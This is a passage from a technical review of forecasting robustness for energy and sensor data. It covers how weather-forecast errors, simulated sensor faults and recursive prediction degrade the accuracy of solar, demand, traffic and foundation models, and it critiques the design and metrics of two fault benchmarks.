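An archive contains only the errors that happened, so it can't show the effect of larger or longer-lasting ones. Chen, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting*, simulated such errors for solar power. They used a physical model to calculate the output of 100 virtual solar plants, 20 in each of five US climate zones, from recorded weather. The forecasting models received 72 hours of history and a weather forecast for the next 24 hours. They were trained on data from 2018 to 2022, validated on 2023 and tested on 2024.

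The most important input is *irradiance*, the solar power that reaches a square metre of level ground. Let $G$ be its actual value and $G_{\mathrm{cs}}$ the value under a cloudless sky. Their ratio $K = G/G_{\mathrm{cs}}$, limited to the range from 0 to 1.2, measures how clear the sky is. The simulated forecast is

$$\tilde{G}_t = \max\left(0,\; G_t + b\,G_{\mathrm{cs},t} + \sigma_t\,\epsilon_t\,G_{\mathrm{cs},t}\right)$$

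with

$$\sigma_t = s\left[1+\alpha(1-K_t)\right], \qquad \epsilon_t = \rho\,\epsilon_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

The constant $b$ makes the forecast too sunny or too cloudy on average. The noise strength $s$ sets the typical size of the random error as a share of clear-sky irradiance, and $\alpha$ makes the error grow under cloud. The persistence $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of successive hours. The fresh noise $\eta_t$ has variance $1-\rho^2$, which keeps the variance of $\epsilon_t$ at 1 for any $\rho$.

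For example, if the clear-sky irradiance is 800 W/m², $s = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the random error has a standard deviation of 160 W/m² under a clear sky and 220 W/m² when clouds block three quarters of the light.

Chen and colleagues modeled their simulated errors on those of the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a US weather model that runs every hour on a 3 km grid. Its irradiance errors in 2024 had an average persistence of about 0.5 and varied more under cloud. After perturbing the irradiance, they recalculated its direct and diffuse parts, since adding noise to each separately could produce combinations that never occur in nature. They added only an offset and independent noise to temperature.

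With perfect weather data, LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, was the most accurate of the six models. Its root mean squared error (RMSE) was below 3% of average output in four of the five zones, but it averaged 27% at a noise strength of 0.3 and about 30% at 0.5. Noise reduced accuracy less for two neural networks: GRU, a recurrent network that processes the series step by step, and PatchTST, which processes it in blocks. In the humid continental zone, the area under the curve of error against noise strength was about 0.28 for LightGBM, 0.20 for PatchTST and 0.18 for GRU.

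The jump from 3% to 27% is so large partly because the plants are virtual. A formula calculates their output from the weather, so a model given perfect weather has almost no other source of error. Real plants also have dirt, shade and equipment faults, which raise the error with perfect weather and lower the degradation ratio.

At a persistence of 0.5, LightGBM's error in the humid continental zone rose from roughly 19% of clear-sky output to over 29% as lead time increased, mostly within the first four to eight hours. The errors of GRU and PatchTST rose much less. After 24 hours, the six models had errors of about 26% to 31% in that zone and 15% to 17% in the arid zone. GRU had the lowest error in every zone, and LightGBM the highest.

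Chen and colleagues describe this as errors accumulating over the horizon. But their formula does not make irradiance errors grow with lead time, and all six models forecast directly, without using earlier predictions as inputs. More likely, the plant's recent output helps for the first few hours and then stops being useful, so the models depend more on the faulty weather forecast.

Noise also changed which inputs the models relied on. An attribution method called SHAP divides each prediction among the inputs that produced it. Under strong noise, the share attributed to future weather fell by a median of 39 percentage points, while the shares of past output and of less disturbed weather variables rose. Chen and colleagues do not say explicitly whether they retrained the models at each noise level. The size of the shift suggests that they did, because a model trained on perfect weather data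 would rely little on other inputs. In that case, the reported losses apply to models trained on noisy weather data, and models trained on clean data could do worse.

### Why independent noise is a poor stand-in

Many robustness tests add independent noise to the actual weather, and these errors average out too easily. In the previous section's example of a demand forecast based on 24 hourly temperatures, independent errors of 5 °C add only about 4 MW² to the mean squared error. Errors of the same size add 12 MW² with a persistence of 0.5 and 50 MW² with a persistence of 0.9.

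In the solar simulations, the persistence of the noise also affected the models' ranking. LightGBM uses a separate model for each lead time, and each one receives the weather forecast for that hour only. It therefore can't average over neighbouring hours, and its error hardly changed with persistence. The neural networks receive all 24 hours and can smooth out independent noise. With independent noise, PatchTST overtook LightGBM in the humid subtropical zone at a noise strength of only about 0.06. At a persistence of 0.7, the networks overtook LightGBM only at higher noise strengths, if at all. GRU did so on the High Plains at 0.19, and two simpler networks never did within the tested range. A test with independent noise would have exaggerated the networks' advantage.

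Real forecast errors also look more plausible than independent noise, which causes visible jumps from hour to hour. In Li's data, the forecast temperature follows a smooth daily curve but misses the time or height of a peak, so the curve itself shows no sign of the error.

The simulation by Chen and colleagues improves on this, but its ranking of models is provisional. They trained with a single random seed, so some of the differences between networks may be due to chance. LightGBM also worked from hand-built summaries of past output, while the networks received the full series, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of its inputs. The formula adds errors to the actual irradiance, the classical structure from the previous section, so at high noise strengths the simulated forecasts probably vary more than real ones.

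### Two real solar plants

Danner and de Meer (2026), in *Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting*, used archived HRRR forecasts and the measured output of two small solar plants in Colorado and Nevada. They first trained 200 neural networks per plant to predict output from satellite estimates of the actual weather. This stage captures the plant's own features, such as the angle of its panels and regular shading. They then ran the same networks on HRRR forecasts for 2022, so any change in the error came from the weather forecast.

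| | Colorado | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error of forecast irradiance (W/m²) | 39.9 | 22.7 |
| Average excess of forecast irradiance (W/m²) | 20.7 | 12.7 |
| Mean absolute power error, satellite weather (W per kW of capacity) | 28.1 | 28.0 |
| Mean absolute power error, forecast weather | 47.3 | 31.2 |
| Average excess of forecast power, satellite weather | −0.1 | −5.5 |
| Average excess of forecast power, forecast weather | 18.3 | 6.6 |

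The plant models were equally accurate, but using forecast weather raised the error by 68% in Colorado and only 11% in Nevada, mainly because HRRR was much less accurate at the Colorado site. In Nevada, the plant model's forecasts also happened to be slightly too low while the weather forecast was too sunny, so the two errors partly cancelled. The same weather errors would therefore probably raise the error of an unbiased plant model by more than 11%.

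HRRR overestimated irradiance on average at both plants and at all seven measuring stations that Danner and de Meer checked. A correction fitted to old forecasts could subtract this bias, but they left it in to keep the plant model independent of the weather model, so that an operator can update or correct one without retraining the other.

Their data also support a persistence of about one half. Errors one hour apart had a correlation of 0.58, and the correlation was lower for hours further apart. The irradiance error was not much larger on the second day of the forecast than on the first, contrary to the common assumption that it grows steadily with lead time.

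### The cost by target and lead time

A weather forecast can be much worse than perfect knowledge and still be very useful. *EnergyBench* (2026) runs a live test in six zones of the European day-ahead electricity market, where models can use only the information available before the market's deadline. Over the first 32 days, adding the weather information available by then roughly halved the error of the foundation model Chronos-2 in every zone, and mattered more than the choice of model.

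*An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) compared weather inputs at one solar site. The RMSE was 12.43 with a weather service's best estimate of the actual weather and 14.05 with forecasts made 24 hours ahead, an increase of 13%. The better of two simple methods without weather data had an error of 18.64, so the imperfect forecasts kept most of the benefit of knowing the weather. The choice of estimate for the actual weather also affected the error, since a different reconstruction gave 13.03.

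The age of the weather forecast matters most for wind power. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026) reports that using a weather model run that is one day older makes forecasts 25–35% less accurate for wind, about 10% for solar and 1.5–3% for demand. One likely reason is that a turbine's output rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed over much of its range, so a 10% error in wind speed becomes an error of about a third in power. Demand also depends on the calendar and habit, which don't change with the age of the forecast.

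The small figure for demand is consistent with the large gaps in Li's study. Li compared weather forecasts with perfect knowledge of the weather, whereas the 1.5–3% is the effect of one extra day of lead time. That figure leaves out the loss of accuracy already present with a day-ahead forecast, which is much of the total.

At longer lead times, adding temperature eventually stops improving demand forecasts. Bashiri Behmiri, Fezzi and Ravazzolo (2023) forecast Italy's average daily demand up to six months ahead in *Incorporating air temperature into mid-term electricity load forecasting models*. They predicted temperature with two simple rules, repeating the latest day's value or averaging the values for the same date over the previous five years. The table shows the RMSE in gigawatt-hours of the best neural network in each group.

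| Lead time | No temperature | Predicted temperature | Actual temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| 3 days | 1.92 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| 7 days | 2.10 | 2.01 | 1.96 |
| 1 month | 2.23 | 2.27 | 2.08 |
| 6 months | 2.22 | 2.35 | 2.17 |

One day ahead, even yesterday's temperature gave nearly all the benefit of the actual temperature. From one month on, the networks did better without temperature than with an estimate of it. A test that assumes perfect forecasts would miss this, because actual temperature lowers the error at every lead time in the table. A proper weather forecast would probably do better than these rules at three to seven days, but it would add little at one month or more.

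An older solar study shows how a weak model can make weather errors look harmless. In *Weather Forecasting Error in Solar Energy Forecasting*, Sangrody, Sarailoo and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on observed weather to predict the daily peak output of a university's rooftop panels, then gave it archived forecasts. Its mean absolute error rose by only about a quarter between one and five days ahead, and they concluded that the network could handle input errors. But much of its error was already present with observed weather, so it had less accuracy to lose, like model B in the first section.

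### Why perfect-forecast tests are so common

The main reason is the shortage of archived weather forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has released a public archive that covers only four years. The current version of HRRR dates from December 2020, and Danner and de Meer found only two suitable plants with enough measurements since then.

A short archive can also leave out the most important season. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) compares measured temperatures with archived ECMWF forecasts as inputs for predicting heat demand in Munich. The archive starts in mid-March 2024 and the models need twelve weeks of history, so the test runs from 7 June to 31 December and leaves out January to May. The test uses hindcasts, which are forecasts for past dates recomputed with one version of the weather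 model. Using one version avoids a change partway through the test, but the hindcasts may differ from the forecasts the operator would have received on the day.

Even with a complete archive, a tester who selects weather forecasts by when the model run started may use one that nobody had yet received. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* found that this mistake can make results look better or worse. At one market deadline, selecting by start time happened to give the most accurate demand forecast of the day, and at another, in summer, the least accurate.

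*Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) points out that many solar studies described as forecasting estimate a plant's output from the weather measured at the same moment. Measured irradiance explains most of the variation in output, so the scores can be very high and aren't comparable with day-ahead scores. The estimates are still useful for filling gaps in a record or spotting a plant that produces less than it should.

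A perfect-forecast test is still useful for evaluating a model alone, as Danner and de Meer did. Li's results show that it is less reliable for choosing between models that differ in how heavily they use the weather. The ranking is more likely to hold in operation when the models use the same weather inputs in similar ways, but only an operational test can confirm it.

A covariate can also be ruled out this way. If the exact temperature does not improve a model's forecasts, a temperature forecast is unlikely to do so. This test works only if the recorded weather is correct. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), adding the recorded weather for the forecast days made all seven tested models worse. That would be surprising in a hot city, where people presumably use a lot of air conditioning, but a check of the data suggested that the weather in the test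 file was probably wrong.

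## Sensor faults in controlled stress tests

Few datasets record when a sensor was faulty and what it should have read, so most studies of sensor faults use artificial ones. The tester runs a forecaster on intact history with a known outcome, corrupts the history in one specific way, runs the same forecaster again and compares both forecasts with the recorded outcome. Suppose the utility's demand forecast has an MSE of 400 MW² with the original temperature readings and 460 MW² after the tester adds 2 °C to each. Only the readings changed, so the offset caused the whole increase, and the degradation ratio is 460/400 = 1.15.

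This method treats the recorded outcome as correct for both versions of the history. That is right for a broken thermometer, which doesn't affect electricity demand, but it would be wrong for a real heat wave, which raises both the readings and the demand.

### Eight faults on four datasets

Windmann and colleagues built SensorFault-Bench from four hourly datasets and give every model 96 hours of history. In two of the datasets, the models forecast a single target six hours ahead. These targets are fine-particle pollution at a Beijing monitoring station, with 11 covariates, and the power of a wind turbine, with 64 covariates. In the other two datasets, the models forecast every series over a 96-hour horizon. ETTh1 contains seven readings from an electricity transformer, and Traffic contains road occupancy at 862 freeway sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area.

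The benchmark applies one fault at a time and draws its severity $s$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each test. At $s = 0$ the fault has no effect, and at $s = 1$ it has the strength listed in the table. Standard deviations in the table are computed from the affected series in the training data.

| Fault | Strength at $s = 1$ | Series affected |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 0.75 standard deviations | up to half |
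| Attenuation | swings shrink to a quarter | up to half |
| Noise | standard deviation of 1 | up to half |
| Spike | 7.5 standard deviations, at one hour | up to half |
| Stretch | fivefold, over half the history | up to half |
| Compression | tenfold, over half the history | up to half |
| Stuck sensor | frozen for nearly the whole history | up to half |
| Missing data | a gap of about half the history | all |

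Severity also determines how many series a fault affects. On ETTh1, noise at a severity of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.5 and affects two of the seven series. Missing data always affects every series at once, as in a power cut. The benchmark fills the gap with the last valid reading and does not flag the filled values in the model's input.

For each fault, the benchmark calculates the degradation ratio over 10,000 test windows, and a model's score is the largest of its eight ratios. Taking the maximum prevents seven harmless faults from hiding a disastrous one. But two models' scores may come from different faults, so a utility worried about one fault should compare the models' errors for that fault.

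### The best clean model and the best model under faults

The comparison includes GRU, PatchTST and the foundation model Chronos-2, all introduced earlier. DLinear is a linear model, ModernTCN is a convolutional network, and TSMixer is a stack of fully connected layers. A naive forecaster repeats the last reading on the two single-target datasets and the last day on the other two. Each cell shows the clean MSE, the MSE under the model's worst fault and, in brackets, their ratio.

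| Model | Beijing pollution | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.353 → 0.477 (1.35) | 0.389 → 0.514 (1.32) | 0.634 → 0.817 (1.29) | 1.270 → 1.537 (1.21) |
| DLinear | 0.329 → 0.536 (1.63) | 0.340 → 0.428 (1.26) | 0.438 → 0.548 (1.25) | 0.684 → 0.806 (1.18) |
| GRU | 0.281 → 0.352 (1.25) | 0.346 → 0.368 (1.06) | 0.664 → 0.707 (1.06) | 0.726 → 0.932 (1.28) |
| ModernTCN | 0.301 → 0.452 (1.50) | 0.336 → 0.397 (1.18) | 0.462 → 0.562 (1.22) | 0.575 → 0.728 (1.27) |
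| TSMixer | 0.359 → 0.414 (1.15) | 0.353 → 0.443 (1.26) | 0.475 → 0.555 (1.17) | 0.631 → 0.814 (1.29) |
| PatchTST | 0.338 → 0.465 (1.38) | 0.354 → 0.426 (1.20) | 0.431 → 0.566 (1.31) | 0.453 → 0.759 (1.68) |
| Chronos-2 | 0.349 → 0.429 (1.23) | 0.401 → 0.466 (1.16) | 0.496 → 0.718 (1.45) | 0.602 → 1.150 (1.91) |

GRU was the best model on the Beijing data with and without faults. On each of the other three datasets, the model with the lowest clean error did not have the lowest error under faults, but the difference was modest. Its error under faults was 8% above the lowest on the turbine data, 3% above on ETTh1 and 4% above on Traffic.

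Whether a utility should give up accuracy on clean inputs for fault tolerance depends on how often faults occur. On Traffic, PatchTST is much more accurate than ModernTCN with clean inputs and slightly less accurate under faults. If the worst fault is present a fraction $q$ of the time, the average errors are $0.453 + 0.306q$ for PatchTST and $0.575 + 0.153q$ for ModernTCN. PatchTST has the lower average until faults are present about 80% of the time. On the turbine data and ETTh1, the same calculation gives a break-even point of a little over 25%. Average squared error alone therefore rarely justifies choosing the fault-tolerant model, though a company that loses most of its money in a few bad hours may still prefer it.

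The ranking of models under faults also depends on the mix of severities. When Windmann and colleagues drew mild faults more often, which lowered the average severity from one half to one third, PatchTST had the lowest error under faults on Traffic too. ModernTCN moved into first place on the turbine data, by about 0.001.

On the two single-target datasets, noise was the worst fault for four of the seven models, and an offset or attenuation was the worst for most of the others. On ETTh1 and Traffic, missing data or a stuck sensor was the worst fault for every model.

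Two versions of the same network can also have similar clean errors but differ in their sensitivity to faults, so a utility that tunes its model on clean data could pick a sensitive version without noticing. Windmann and colleagues repeated training and tuning with three random seeds, and the leading models stayed the same. But PatchTST's ratio on the Beijing data was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35, while its clean error stayed between 0.330 and 0.338. They then examined 14 PatchTST configurations from the second run whose clean validation errors were within 3% of the best. Four, all wide networks with a high learning rate, were very sensitive to spikes and had an average ratio of 2.39. The other ten averaged 1.33.

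### Covariates and the target's own history

The benchmark picks at random which series to corrupt, so faults can appear in covariates, the target's own past readings or both. On the two single-target datasets, the selection rule includes the target in roughly a quarter of the tests. Missing-data faults always affect the target. On ETTh1 and Traffic, every series is a target, so every fault corrupts the history of a series the model has to forecast.

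The naive forecaster repeats the target's last reading and uses no covariates, so its whole increase in error comes from faults in the target's own history. Noise of standard deviation $s$ in that reading adds $s^2$ to the squared error. Averaged over all severities and selections of series, the expected increase is about 0.127 on the Beijing data and 0.126 on the turbine data. The measured increases were 0.124 and 0.125. The learned models' errors can come from the target's history or from the covariates, and the scores don't separate the two. DLinear's error on the Beijing data rose by 0.207, so its weights amplified the noise more than repeating the last reading would have.

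Windmann and colleagues also had the models forecast only the transformer's oil temperature on ETTh1, instead of all seven series, while keeping the inputs and faults the same. This changed the worst fault from missing or stuck data to noise or attenuation for all seven models at a horizon of 96 hours, and for six of them at six hours. Shortening the horizon had much less effect on which kind of fault was worst.

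Oil temperature probably reacts this way because it changes slowly. Over six hours, the naive forecast has an MSE of 0.021 for oil temperature, compared with 0.465 for all seven series. A frozen reading of a slow series stays close to the true value for hours, while noise makes the reading wrong immediately.

In the same experiment, the ratio of noisy to clean MSE depended strongly on the clean MSE. Noise raised the naive forecaster's MSE for oil temperature by nearly the same amount at both horizons, 0.139 at six hours and 0.129 at 96 hours. But the clean MSE was 0.021 at six hours and 0.132 at 96 hours, so the ratio fell from 7.5 to 2.0.

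To measure the damage from faulty covariates alone, a test has to leave the target's history intact, as Hu and Ai's noise test on electricity prices did. Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026) did this for road traffic in *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*. They kept one group of detectors working throughout, switched off others, and scored forecasts only for the group that kept working. They replaced each failed detector's readings with its average from the training data, a common fallback in monitoring systems.

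Their forecaster condenses all the detectors into one shared summary and uses it in every forecast, so a substituted value from one detector affects the forecasts for all the others. They compared it with a history-only baseline, which forecasts each detector from its own past. On the PEMS03 highway network, the shared model's MSE was 42.9% below the baseline's when all detectors worked, but 7.4% above it after half the network failed. On the other two highway networks, the shared model lost some of its advantage but still had a lower MSE than the baseline. The test was severe because the simulated failures lasted for the whole input window, but it shows that failed covariates can cancel the entire benefit of using covariates, even when the target's own sensor works.

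### Faults that look like real changes

A second benchmark of 2026 produced far larger numbers. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 models on six datasets of energy, electricity load and weather records. The models received 336 time steps of history and forecast the next 96. The faults come in four types, each at five levels of difficulty:

- A *time-warped shock* adds a brief spike, burst or shift to a series and then displaces or stretches it in time.
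- A *dependency fracture* adds a shared event to several related series, but with the wrong delays, sizes or signs.
- A *regime transition* changes a series' trend, level and seasonal pattern near the end of the history and removes blocks of readings around the change.
- A *cascading failure* starts with a faulty sensor, passes the error on to other series after a delay and then causes gaps in them.

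The benchmark places each fault where it should affect the forecast most. It searches for parts of the history that contain a change of pattern, lie near a peak or trough, or vary a lot. It also hides candidate windows from a reference model and measures how much the forecast changes.

The first two types corrupt the readings for a short time and did little harm. The median increase in error was about 3.7% for shocks and 0.1% for dependency fractures. The other two types rewrite the recorded behaviour of one or more series, and their median increases were about 18,000% and 1,400%. The table shows averages over all four types for some of the models. (The ratios are averages over the datasets, so they differ from the quotient of the two errors.)

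| Model | Clean MSE | MSE with faults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |
| FEDformer (transformer that splits off trend and season) | 1.072 | 24.29 | 22.6 |
| N-BEATS (fully connected network) | 0.449 | 21.59 | 54.6 |
| Naive (repeats the last reading) | 1.238 | 129.5 | 105.7 |
| iTransformer (attention across series) | 0.529 | 83.16 | 272 |
| TimesFM (foundation model) | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 |

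Zhao and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion than their results support. They conclude that models that are more accurate on clean data tend to be less robust, and that choosing a model by its error on clean data can favour the most fragile one.

The regime-transition fault changes the history as if the process itself had changed. From a time $\tau$ onwards, the trend $T_t$ becomes

$$\tilde{T}_t = T_t + \Delta_\beta\,(t-\tau) + \Delta_b$$

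where $\Delta_b$ shifts the level and $\Delta_\beta$ changes the slope. The outcome, however, remains the original one. Suppose the utility's demand is steady at 1,000 MW, and the altered history shows it rising by 10 MW per hour for the last 20 hours. A forecaster that starts from 1,200 MW is now wrong by 200 MW. If a large factory had really started up, the same forecast would have been right and a forecast of 1,000 MW would have been wrong. The benchmark therefore penalises models for following evidence that they would need to follow in a real regime change. The cascading failure has a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues describe it as dragging the true state of other parts of the system along with it, but a system whose true state had moved would also have a different future.

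*Contrastive Time Series Forecasting with Anomalies* (2025) tests models separately on anomalies that occur only in the input and on anomalies that continue into the forecast period. A good forecaster should ignore the first kind and follow the second, so a model can't score well on both by ignoring everything unusual.

The changes are also extremely large. The naive forecaster's extra squared error is roughly the square of how far a fault moved the last reading. Its clean error of about 1 suggests that the data are in units of standard deviations. If the two mild fault types added almost nothing to its error, the other two moved the last reading by nearly 5 standard deviations at the lowest difficulty and about 24 at the highest. For a temperature with a standard deviation of 5 °C, those are errors of about 24 °C and 119 °C. A simple range check would catch the larger error before it reached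 the forecaster. The strongest lasting offset in SensorFault-Bench is 0.75 standard deviations, which explains much of the gap between ratios below 2 and ratios in the hundreds.

The size of the faults probably also explains the success of the LSTM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks smooth out a fault. Smoothing would reduce the damage, but the damage would still grow with the fault, and the LSTM's error rose only from 0.77 at the lowest difficulty to 0.79 at the highest. More likely, the LSTM's units saturate, which is an advantage against absurd readings. Under faults, only GRU had a lower average error than the LSTM, and the two were nearly equal. With clean inputs, though, the LSTM's error was 63% higher than that of N-BEATS.

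Small clean errors inflate the ratios further. On the Electricity dataset, which has 321 series, the ratio was 2,090 for TimesFM and 85 for the naive forecaster, but their errors under faults were 214 and 171, a difference of only 25%. TimesFM's ratio was much higher because its clean error was about 0.10, compared with about 2.0 for the naive forecaster. Zhao and colleagues attribute the extreme ratios on this dataset to its many series, but TimesFM's error under faults was slightly higher on ETTh1, which has seven series.

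Dividing by clean error also affects the ranking behind their main conclusion. They rank robustness by the median percentage increase in error, which puts the naive forecaster fourth and N-BEATS seventh, although the naive forecaster's average error under faults was six times that of N-BEATS. The same increase in error is a larger percentage for a model with a smaller clean error, so a negative relation between clean accuracy and robustness arises partly from the way robustness is measured. When they instead ranked models by their errors under each fault type, the clean ranking predicted the new ranking very well for the two mild types but not at all for the two severe ones.

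Each combination of dataset, fault type and difficulty has only 20 test windows. That is enough to show a hundredfold increase, but differences between similar models could be due to chance.

### Foundation models in the two benchmarks

TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, the three foundation models in TS-Fault, had the three highest ratios and the three largest absolute increases in error, so their fragility is not only a result of dividing by a small number. But their errors under faults were only 18% to 28% higher than the naive forecaster's. They did about as badly as any method that treats the latest readings as correct, and somewhat worse if they also continued the false trend.

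In SensorFault-Bench, Chronos-2 had the highest ratio of all seven models on ETTh1 and Traffic, but the second-lowest on the Beijing and turbine data. With clean inputs, it was barely more accurate than repeating the last reading on the Beijing data and less accurate on the turbine data. It therefore had little accuracy to lose, so the low ratios are not a reason to choose it.

In both benchmarks, long-lasting faults that look like normal behaviour raised foundation models' errors the most. In TS-Fault, brief shocks raised their median error by only 2% to 8%. In SensorFault-Bench, noise, offsets and other value faults raised Chronos-2's error by at most 15% on ETTh1 and 12% on Traffic, while a stuck sensor raised it by 45% and 91%. Windmann and colleagues suggest a plausible reason, though their tests don't establish it. A foundation model hasn't been trained on the system it is forecasting,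 so it has only the input window for telling whether a flat line is a broken sensor or a quiet period. A model trained on years of data from the same freeway has at least learned that traffic is never constant for three days.

These results may not apply to newer foundation models. *$t_0$* lists several that forecast more accurately than Chronos-2 on a standard benchmark, including TimesFM-3.0 and TiRex-2. Both learned from data with blocks of readings blanked out, which could help them with gaps, but not necessarily in a test like SensorFault-Bench, where the gaps are filled with ordinary numbers that aren't marked as missing.

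### Recorded failures

Both benchmarks use simulated faults. Windmann and colleagues say that their benchmark's scores can't certify a system as safe, and that a company should check a model against recorded faults from its own equipment. Simulated faults don't reproduce how often each real fault occurs, how long it lasts or which faults occur together. For example, Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which a low battery affected every temperature sensor at once, while most faults in their benchmark affect at most half of the series.

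In real records, a sensor that has failed often can't supply the outcome either. Huang and Chang (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, studied outages in public traffic and air-quality data. Their recurrent network produced prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the actual value 90% of the time. They measured the *coverage*, the share of actual values that fell inside the range, for all forecasts and for those made after a sensor had missed more than 12 readings in a row. The network's input covers 12 readings, so after such a gap it contained no actual measurements from that sensor.

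| Data | Coverage, all forecasts | Coverage after long gaps |
|---|---|---|
| METR-LA (traffic) | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| AQI-36 (air quality) | 91.8% | 57.5% |
| AQI-437 (air quality) | 91.9% | 79.3% |

The overall figures look fine because long gaps make up a small part of the forecasts that can be scored. Someone who relied on the intervals during an outage at an AQI-36 station would have found the actual value outside them more than 40% of the time. (The two air-quality datasets share stations, so they don't count as independent evidence.)

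The small drop on METR-LA is uncertain because only 7.6% of the roughly 1.6 million forecasts made after long gaps have a recorded outcome. The sensors were usually still out during the forecast period. True coverage could be anywhere from about 7%, if none of the unrecorded outcomes fell inside their intervals, to about 99%, if all of them did. Huang and Chang also ran 30 stricter tests that allow for dependence between sensors and between successive forecasts, but none could confirm or rule out adequate coverage. The outages are identified by codes in the published data, which don't distinguish hardware failures from data that went missing later.

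Failed covariates are easier to study because the target's own sensor keeps recording. *HealDA* (2026), for example, presents an AI system that estimates the current state of the atmosphere from observations, including those from satellite instruments called microwave sounders. The 2022 test data contain short gaps and month-long outages in several of these instruments. Some of the largest temporary errors, especially in humidity, coincide with the long outages, for instance in May 2022.

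The timing suggests that the missing inputs caused the errors, but there was no second run with complete data to confirm it. The long outages may also be mistakes in the published dataset rather than instrument failures. *HealDA* still describes the system as reasonably robust to lost sensors. Conventional weather models should be less affected by an outage because they carry information forward from earlier observations, whereas this system starts afresh from the current ones each time.

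## Why error grows when a forecaster uses its own predictions

A recursive forecaster uses its own predictions as inputs from the second step on, so its inputs contain errors even if every covariate is correct. Whether these errors grow depends on how strongly they affect the model's output.

### How one error leads to the next

Suppose first that next hour's demand follows from this hour's by an exact rule, $y_{t+1} = f(y_t)$, with no randomness. The model has learned a rule $g$ that is close to $f$ but not identical. Let $e_h$ be the size of the error after $h$ steps. Adding and subtracting $g(y_{T+h})$ splits the next error into two parts:

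$$e_{h+1} = |f(y_{T+h}) - g(\hat{y}_{T+h})| \le |f(y_{T+h}) - g(y_{T+h})| + |g(y_{T+h}) - g(\hat{y}_{T+h})|$$

The first part is the error the model would make if it had the true value as input. Suppose this is never more than $\varepsilon$. The second part is the old error after it has passed through the model. If $g$ stretches the difference between two inputs by at most a factor $L$ (its *Lipschitz constant*), the second part is at most $Le_h$. So each step multiplies the old error by up to $L$ and adds up to $\varepsilon$. Starting from an accurate value, the error after $H$ steps is at most

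$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \begin{cases} \varepsilon\,\dfrac{L^H-1}{L-1}, & L \ne 1 \\[2mm] H\varepsilon, & L = 1 \end{cases}$$

*SJEPA* (2026), a paper on learned models of dynamics, gives this bound with an extra term, $L^He_0$, for error in the starting value. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contains an earlier version. *Closing the Loop* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the bound to language models that forecast time series. The table shows the bound in multiples of $\varepsilon$.

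| Steps | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.7 | 6 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 7.2 | 12 | 21 |
| 24 | 9.2 | 24 | 88 |
| 48 | 9.9 | 48 | 960 |

With $L = 0.9$, the error never exceeds $10\varepsilon$, however long the forecast. With $L = 1$, the error can grow linearly with the horizon, and with $L = 1.1$ it can grow exponentially. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves every number in the table but doesn't change the proportional growth in each column.

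The value of $L$ also determines which errors matter most. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives the bound with a separate error for each step, so an error in the first of 24 hours has weight $L^{23}$ in the bound for the final hour. That weight is about 9 for $L = 1.1$ and 0.09 for $L = 0.9$.

The bound is a worst case, in which every step adds the largest possible error and all the errors are in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues point out that a recursive forecaster does not necessarily diverge.

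For a model with several lags, the bound can be far larger than the actual error. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 times the latest value plus 0.3 times the one before. Its input is a pair of values, and at each step the newer value moves into the older position with its full error, so $L$ is at least 1 for any model with two or more lags if we measure differences between inputs by Euclidean distance. Here $L$ is about 1.13, and the bound after 24 steps is about $130\varepsilon$. But the two coefficients add up to 0.8, so the actual error can't exceed $\varepsilon/(1-0.8) = 5\varepsilon$. An $L$ above 1 therefore doesn't prove that errors will grow.

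In the derivation above, $\varepsilon$ is the model's error on true past values, which an ordinary one-step test measures. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) splits the error the other way, using the true system's $L$ instead of the model's. The one-step error must then be small on the model's own predictions, which may differ from anything in its training data. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

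### In a stable system, the error rises and then fades

Let $y$ now be the difference between demand and its average, and suppose it follows a first-order autoregression:

$$y_{t+1} = 0.9\,y_t + \text{noise}$$

On average, a tenth of any deviation from average demand disappears each hour, so the true coefficient is 0.9. The utility estimates it as 0.92 from a limited sample. If $y_T$ is the current deviation, the best forecast for $h$ hours ahead is $0.9^h y_T$, but the model predicts $0.92^h y_T$. The difference between $0.92^h$ and $0.9^h$ is 0.020 at one step, 0.086 at ten steps and 0.010 at fifty. The table shows the effect on the forecast if demand is currently 100 MW above average and the hourly noise has a standard deviation of 20 MW.

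| Lead time (hours) | Best forecast (MW) | Model's forecast (MW) | Difference (MW) | Unavoidable error, standard deviation (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 43.4 | 8.6 | 43.0 |
| 24 | 8.0 | 13.5 | 5.5 | 45.7 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 45.9 |

The difference between the two forecasts grows at first because the model reapplies its wrong coefficient every hour. But both forecasts are also returning to the average, and near the average a wrong coefficient has little effect. The difference peaks after 11 hours, at a little over four times its first value, and then shrinks.

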